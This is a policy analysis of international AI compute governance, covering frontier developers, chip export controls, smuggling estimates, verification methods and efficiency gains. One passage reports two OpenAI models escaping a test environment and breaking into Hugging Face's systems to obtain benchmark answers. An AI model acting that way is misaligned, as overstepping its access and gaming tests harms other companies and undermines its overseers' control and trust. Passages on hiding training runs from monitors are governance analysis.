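A list from 2023 helps show how stable the group has been. In July of that year, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven leading companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two years later, only five of them were among Epoch AI's 12 developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The other seven developers, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu, were not on the White House list. Some of these gaps are unsurprising, because that list was American and was not meant to cover the world. The overlap is also larger when counted by models, since the five companies made 23 of the 33. But xAI made Grok-3,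 which had the largest training run by a factor of three.

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023. In February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A company can evidently go from its founding to the largest known training run in about two years, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company also founded in 2023, is harder to identify. It is missing from both the White House list and Epoch AI's because it built competitive models with less compute than the threshold. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, started in the same year and would have been missing too. Amazon, by contrast, was on the White House list well before it launched its Nova models in December 2024.

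Companies also leave the frontier. Inflection has two models on Epoch AI's list, but it stopped competing at the frontier in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff.

The newcomers raised money, recruited staff and published results under their own names, so anyone who updated a register every six months could have added them. New entrants are a greater problem for a treaty that names particular companies, or that gives governments seats because those companies are based in their countries. Rules that apply to any developer above a threshold handle them better, provided the threshold is low enough to include a company like DeepSeek.

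The world has enough AI compute to support more frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced ones together probably used less than half of it, with OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the total. A newcomer could find chips to rent, but an agency could easily approach the few companies that own most of them.

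### Could middle powers build a frontier model?

Governments might become developers too. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. The United States controls about 75% of global AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues accept that no bridge power could keep up alone, but argue that together these countries could feasibly produce frontier models.

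Abecassis and colleagues base this on Europe's computing power, the supply of researchers, and access to training data. Europe already has the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, with 24,000 AI chips, and is due to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract many of them. Most training data is public, and partners could share the cost of the expert-labelled data that is not. They also point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier while spending less.

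The arithmetic supports them for a single training run. If each of Jupiter's chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the machine would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks at full speed, or four months at a more realistic 40%. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less compute than that.

A frontier developer, however, has to pay for much more than the final training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.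 The EU commitments that Abecassis and colleagues cite, a little over €20 billion, would pay for roughly two such quarters.

Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take significantly more investment. They also argue that money is not enough, citing Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but appears to have struggled because it had too few leading researchers. The partnership could plausibly build one model near the frontier, but the memo gives much less reason to think that it could stay there.

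If the partnership succeeded, the premise that frontier developers are few and can be identified would still largely hold. There would be one more developer, and it would be about as easy to identify as any, because several parliaments would vote on its budget. Its success would matter more for the buy-in premise, because an agreement between the United States and China would no longer cover every frontier developer.

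### The case that the premise still holds

The group at the very top has been stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models in December 2026, and all three were on the White House list. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, with entries up to late November 2026, still credits the most powerful systems to "a handful" of companies and laboratories, the same words Hausenloy and colleagues used in 2023. It adds, however, that the line-up is changing fast. Epoch AI chose the same three companies, plus Meta and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI), when it set out to estimate how much compute the leading developers use. Open-weight developers follow some months behind.

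Governments have also identified these companies easily. In the summer of 2026, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that American restrictions had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

High costs are a large part of why frontier developers are few. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce projections in which the cost of the leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the chip cluster it uses rises from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Epoch AI already puts the cost of the largest known AI data centre, which serves Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. Few organisations can raise such sums, and revenue helps those that already have customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic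 together earn from AI.

The evidence that individual runs keep growing is weaker than the evidence about budgets. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the largest known run, Grok 4, is barely bigger than Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Either companies have kept larger runs secret or they now spend much of their extra compute on other things. The second possibility would be a problem for an agency, because the need for a huge research budget makes it hard to lead the field but much less hard to reproduce what the leaders could do a year ago.

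In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded from Anthropic's figures that clusters no agreement would monitor may soon be big enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures describe only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether unmonitored clusters are big enough depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If they need little enough, far more organisations could build such a model than are at the frontier, and the publicity that makes commercial developers easy to find would not help identify a state laboratory that has no customers.

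### Known developers with unknown models

Even a complete list of developers can leave out the systems that matter most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that, OpenAI said, "was never intended for public release". Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The public learned of the prototype because it had attacked another company, even though OpenAI may be the best-known AI developer in the world.

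Anthropic had unreleased models of its own. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that included three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The September model scores 181.8 and the November model 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The November model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that is stronger than its public ones. Outsiders know about these systems because the companies chose to describe them, and Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data.

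By late 2026 the strongest models at two of the three leading developers were not on the market. The forecasts leave out such models. Kumar and Manning counted released models, and Epoch AI counted publicly known ones, reasoning that the largest models of any period would probably be public.

This is workable for a standards body that audits national regulators, since it mainly needs the developers' names. But inspectors would need developers to report new systems during training, or at the latest before their own staff start using them, because a model can do damage before it has any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access. So far, such access depends largely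 on the developer's consent.

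## Premise two: AI chips can be counted and withheld

A developer can keep a model secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but it still needs chips to train one. This premise is that governments can count those chips and withhold them. American export controls have been testing both claims since October 2022.

### Why compute looked like uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain. Fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, resembles compute more closely in some of these properties than in others.

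Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a grid connection. Border guards can detect radioactive material in transit by its radiation, but chips emit none. Chips become conspicuous only when somebody installs thousands of them together and switches them on, and even then the site may be underground or inside another industrial plant.

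Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Uranium is more excludable than compute because a state must have the material to use it, while a customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia remotely.

Compute can be quantified because chips come in units with a known speed, memory and bandwidth, much as inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. But unlike a bomb, which needs a minimum amount of material, a training run has no minimum number of chips. Half as many chips can do the same job in roughly twice the time, and they can then be reused for the next job. A count of chips gives only the rate of computing, so an agency also has to know how long the chips ran to work out the total.

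Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. Nuclear inspectors worry about "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar calculation is possible for AI. An H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing other chips, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a realistic 40% of full speed, roughly 16,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. If an agency lost track of that many H100s, the missing chips would be enough for the final training run of most Claude models released in 2026. Gains in algorithmic efficiency keep lowering the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model.

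### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The fourth property, concentration, made the other three look usable. Factories that make AI chips buy lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use it. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designs chips for others to manufacture, and Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre AI processors at over 90%.

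Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make this memory. Server companies then build the finished chips into racks, which data-centre operators install and AI developers buy or rent.

The early steps of the chip supply chain are more concentrated than anything in the nuclear trade, but by the time chips reach server builders, resellers and cloud companies, hundreds of firms in dozens of countries may handle them. The losses have come at these later steps, while controls on the early ones have held up better. China still cannot legally buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI expects it to have no equivalent of its own until after 2030.

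The number of chips is also large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter, and the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A register of new chips is still quite practical because few factories make them and each chip can carry its own identifier, but keeping the register accurate after the first sale is much harder.

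### Four years of export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance levels, and it tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export the H20 to China, and in July it lifted that restriction. China then restricted imports of the H20.

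The rules for other countries also kept changing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

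In December 2025 Washington also decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which was far better than the H20. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, described it as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export to China. The terms included a 25% charge and a cap on volume. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips. It also expresses doubt that American officials could enforce the conditions inside China.

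In any case, most of the chips did not arrive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, export rules require Chinese customers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. A company that follows both instructions cannot use the chips anywhere. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

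If an agency punished offenders by cutting off their chips, the penalty would depend on American policy, which changed direction several times in four years. The penalty would also have little effect on a government that is already refusing some of the chips it is offered.

### How many chips went missing

The best evidence on smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the total in two ways. One starts with the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which involve about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

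The other estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each, added an allowance for buyers who avoid this market, and got about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

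CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is close, at 169,000, but Epoch AI took much of its market model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The underlying evidence is also limited. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

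The uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled matters less than its width suggests, because even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 18 times the 16,000 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, and most probably never worked together on one model. But with that many chips unaccounted for, an agency could not vouch that there was no secret project.

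Counting chips can at least reveal that something is wrong, as it does in an IAEA audit. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. National trade statistics can also reveal discrepancies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

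A discrepancy only starts an inquiry, and an inquiry can last far longer than a training run, which takes a few months. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents visited Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the following month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

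### Chips for rent

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Until late 2026, American rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent advanced chips in a data centre abroad, subject to some checks on the customer and the purpose, because the controls applied to the movement of hardware.

A new export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials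 see a high risk of diversion, but exempts many American buyers.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 750 H100s, counted across all the linked data centres that serve such customers. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Operators who obey the rule can therefore no longer rent out enough compute for a Chinese frontier training run unless someone applies for a licence.

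The rule may help an agency most by creating records of who is computing where, since overseas data centres that serve these customers must now identify their end users. But those records will go to the United States, and no international body has a right to see them. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

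### China's own chips

Withholding chips is less effective against a country that can make its own. China does, though still in small quantities and at lower quality. Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading chip designer, shows the gap.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
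| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. This is partly because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, can fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. One of its systems joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

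Memory is the tighter limit for now. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up those stocks in 2026. Half of this year's chips use a slower type of memory because fast memory is scarce. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's entire domestic supply, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in that year.

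These comparisons matter to someone who wants China to stay behind the United States, but an agency worried about dangerous models anywhere has to look at the absolute amount of computing power. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s would make up 55 clusters, each able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. That figure overstates what China can do, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, much of the fast memory was foreign, and most of the chips will run models for users rather than train new ones. But even if only a tenth of that capacity were usable for training, it would still be several times what one such run needs.

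### Where a chip is and what it computes

Outsiders can learn a lot about Chinese hardware without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling equipment visible in them, and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers. The site has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, one of the largest AI data centres, but at 40% of full speed it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

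National totals are less certain. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because reliable information is scarce, and it left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

None of this reveals what the chips compute. A satellite image of Horinger looks the same whether the site is answering customers' questions or training a model to find software vulnerabilities. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. They add that most data centres also run non-AI work, and that states would probably find foreign monitoring of their computing jobs with current techniques too intrusive to accept. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*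 argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless it requires sellers to identify their customers.

A nuclear inspector has an easier task, since uranium's enrichment level shows how far someone has processed it, whereas a chip keeps no comparable trace of its past work. An agency therefore needs separate methods for each of the two questions, and the two sets of methods are at very different stages of development. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. The main ones for verification are below.

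| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade records | Where chips were shipped | Ready |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Ready |
| Monitoring of electricity use | That a large cluster is running | Ready for rough detection |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
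| Cloud records and workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | Ready if the operator cooperates |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Which computation produced a model | Needs research and development |
| Attestation by secure hardware | What a job did, without exposing its code | Needs research and development |
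| Joint cryptographic approval | That no large run starts without other governments' consent | Speculative |

Most methods for locating chips are ready or nearly ready. A location check, for example, times a signal between the chip and servers at known locations. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

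Methods for finding out what chips compute are ready only for use with honest operators. Classifiers have recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise training. The H100 contains secure hardware that can verify what software the chip is running, but the current version cannot do this for many chips working together, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

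A treaty between rivals needs the methods that do not yet exist in working form. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's hardware. If they had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that governments could lose the power to impose such designs by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and training spreads to more sites.

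Ansari requires only that tampering with metering hardware leave evidence an inspector can find, not that it be impossible. IAEA seals work on the same principle. To cheat on a large scale, a state would have to alter thousands of chips without leaving a trace on any that inspectors sampled.

Until then, if a state declares its chips honestly and inspectors confirm the number, the agency can still know the most computing those chips could have done. But running models takes up so much of that computing that other work could be hidden within it. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the operator would need to misreport only 16% of the work to hide the run described earlier.

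### Training over the internet

All these methods assume that frontier training happens in a few large buildings. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them close to each other. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for a while before it shares its results. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 this way synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which is infrequent enough for ordinary internet connections to handle.

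Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to research that Ansari cites. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is well below MAGIC's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1/8,000 of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

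On that evidence, decentralised training did not threaten the chip premise at the frontier, and researchers remain unsure whether it can keep up. It would threaten the premise more if models far below the frontier became dangerous. Ansari thinks frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods continue to scale. Regulators already face a milder version of this problem, because a developer can divide work among several cloud companies. None of them sees the whole job, so their reports are of limited use unless somebody combines them.

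### The strongest lever, or a rival supply chain?

Anthropic's leaders have been among the firmest defenders of chip controls. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra argued that China has plenty of electricity and talent but is short of compute. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on Anthropic's website that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Amodei called withholding them the "most efficient and direct way" to prevent an authoritarian state from taking the lead, but conceded that distillation lets Chinese developers partly evade the controls.

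Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Some of its numbers also look too high. Chhabra said that production of American-designed chips was probably two orders of magnitude greater than China's, but Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put Nvidia's lead over Huawei at less than six to one in units. The wider claim is still sound, because Nvidia's lead in total computing power is about 25 to one in 2026 and China does depend on foreign memory and machinery. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

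Critics answer that the controls are helping to create the competitor they were meant to hold back. Yoon and colleagues, cited by Ansari, modelled export controls as a game between two countries. In their model, very strict controls backfired by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let circumvention continue. Sastry and colleagues had also warned that American controls give others a reason to build a supply chain without American parts.

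There are signs of such a chain. Tom's Hardware cites a Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, but how much of V4's training those chips did is less clear. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the expensive initial stage and much cheaper later ones, and that Huawei did not specify which had used its hardware.

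It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China was investing heavily in its own chips long before 2022, and when the United States reopened sales of the H20 and later the H200, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway. Loosening the controls would not necessarily bring Chinese developers back to American hardware.

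The two sides are also arguing mainly about who will lead, whereas an agency would have to count the chips. Its register would start from the records of TSMC, Nvidia and a few other firms that the United States and its allies can regulate. Any meters or location checks those governments required would be built into the same firms' chips. A processor designed by Huawei, made by SMIC and fitted with Chinese memory would not appear in those records or carry those devices. Satellites could still find the largest Chinese data centres, but to count the chips inside, inspectors would need Beijing to let them into the factories as well.

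## Premise three: training compute shows which models are dangerous

Even if inspectors could enter every chip factory and data centre and work out how many operations each training run had used, the figures would be useful only if bigger runs produced more dangerous models. The compute-measure premise is that bigger runs do so reliably enough for an agency to decide from a run's size which projects to inspect or forbid.

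### Why thresholds count operations

The premise starts from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found between a language model's size, the amount of text it trains on and how well it predicts new text. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. Raising N or D lowers the loss but takes more compute, because training requires about 6ND operations. A developer can therefore predict fairly well how much a bigger run will improve a model.

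Training compute gives regulators an early indicator, which, as Belfield pointed out, tests of a finished model cannot provide. A FLOP is also the same unit in every laboratory.

The link between prediction error and danger is much weaker. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish a model's performance, a direct measure such as loss, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Performance improves gradually, but a capability such as writing working code may appear abruptly. Any FLOP threshold is therefore partly a guess about how much compute will produce a given capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities,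 and they propose low limits for that reason.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Even a good guess at how much compute a capability needs goes out of date. If a capability needs C FLOP today, and better methods and data cut that requirement by a factor of g every year, it will need C/gᵗ FLOP after t years.

With g = 3, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The requirement falls to 10²⁴ when 3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. An agency that set a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold because of this capability, and left it unchanged, would by then be ignoring training runs that produce the same capability with a hundredth of that compute.

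Limits on chips loosen in the same way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. To stay equally strict with g = 3, that limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two and 0.6 after three. Once the limit fell below one chip, the agency would have to monitor every H100 in the world. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that price, an owner could keep only about $18,500 worth of hardware unmonitored after three years.

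Leaving the limit at 16 becomes dangerous as training times fall. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives inspectors a fair chance of finding them. After three years of gains at g = 3, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 67 days.

### How fast efficiency improves

The result depends heavily on g, and the best-known estimate of it comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). (Anson Ho, the first author, is not the Ho who led the 2023 proposal for four international institutions.) The paper uses results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or the older Penn Treebank collection.

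Newer models were usually also bigger, so the researchers had to separate the effect of size from that of better methods. They fitted a version of the scaling law in which each year multiplies the "effective" number of parameters and the "effective" amount of data. If a 2022 model predicts text better than its size and data would have allowed in 2016, they attribute the difference to better methods. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

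In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, close to the 3.2 implied by the footnote in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The interval is wide enough that what an agency would have to do depends on where in it the true value lies.

| Compute requirement halves every | g | Years for a 10²⁶ capability to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | A 16-chip limit after three years |
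|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months (slow end) | 1.8 | 7.9 | 2.8 chips |
| 8.4 months (central estimate) | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| 7.6 months (the worked examples) | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 4.5 months (fast end) | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.06 |

At the slow end of the interval, an agency could revise its threshold every few years, at about the pace of ordinary treaty bodies. At the fast end, it would have to cut the threshold by more than half every year. The interval covers only one version of the formula. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, it widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

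Their method also measures how well a model predicts text, so it leaves out the large improvements that developers make after this first stage of training. It doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, but an agency doesn't need that distinction because both lower the cost of a training run.

### Whether the gains reach small developers

If efficiency gains went mainly to companies with enormous computers, a compute threshold would loosen much more slowly for everyone else. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for something like this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for the improvements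 they could not test brought the total to less than a hundredfold, while earlier work had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute for a weak model and 29 times less for a somewhat better one. Extending that trend to 2023 budgets, which they take as 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold saving from this change alone. A better rule for balancing model size against data, along with several smaller improvements, brought the total saving to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 10²⁴ FLOP after 6.2 years.

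Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has helped large developers more than small ones, but the small developers in their experiments are too small for this to reassure an agency. The researchers suggest that a developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP might have seen only a 20-fold gain over a decade. One H100 performs that many operations in about 25 seconds. The 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could match the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 24 days, so their owner would count as a large developer in these experiments and would get most of the gains.

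The trend is also extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it stops in 2023. According to the paper, g depends on which model is used as the baseline. One recent design activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of successively larger models of this kind grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A rate that describes the past decade may therefore be wrong for the next two years, and an agency would do better to keep re-estimating g from recent models than to write a figure into a treaty.

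A strict limit might also change g. Gundlach and colleagues think that restricting compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably, because researchers could not discover improvements that appear only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their findings but suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Nobody has tried such a limit, so either outcome is possible. The second would be a problem for the draft treaty, because its limits would encourage the research most likely to defeat them.

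The most recent evidence, which comes from companies, is that most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model, although some of them advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. The comparison shows that the size of a run is now a poor way to rank models, but it can't give a reliable value for g, because one company may simply be better at training than the other. IT之家 reports Sam McCandlish's view that recent gains owe much to better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on them. McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. According to 机器之心, Kaplan suggested that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding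 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

### What DeepSeek's figures include

DeepSeek became the best-known example of cheap training in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The $5.576 million cost reported around the world assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

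The compute figure is credible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, list R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. R1's total is less than half the European Union's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the California and New York threshold, but four times the limit proposed for MAGIC.

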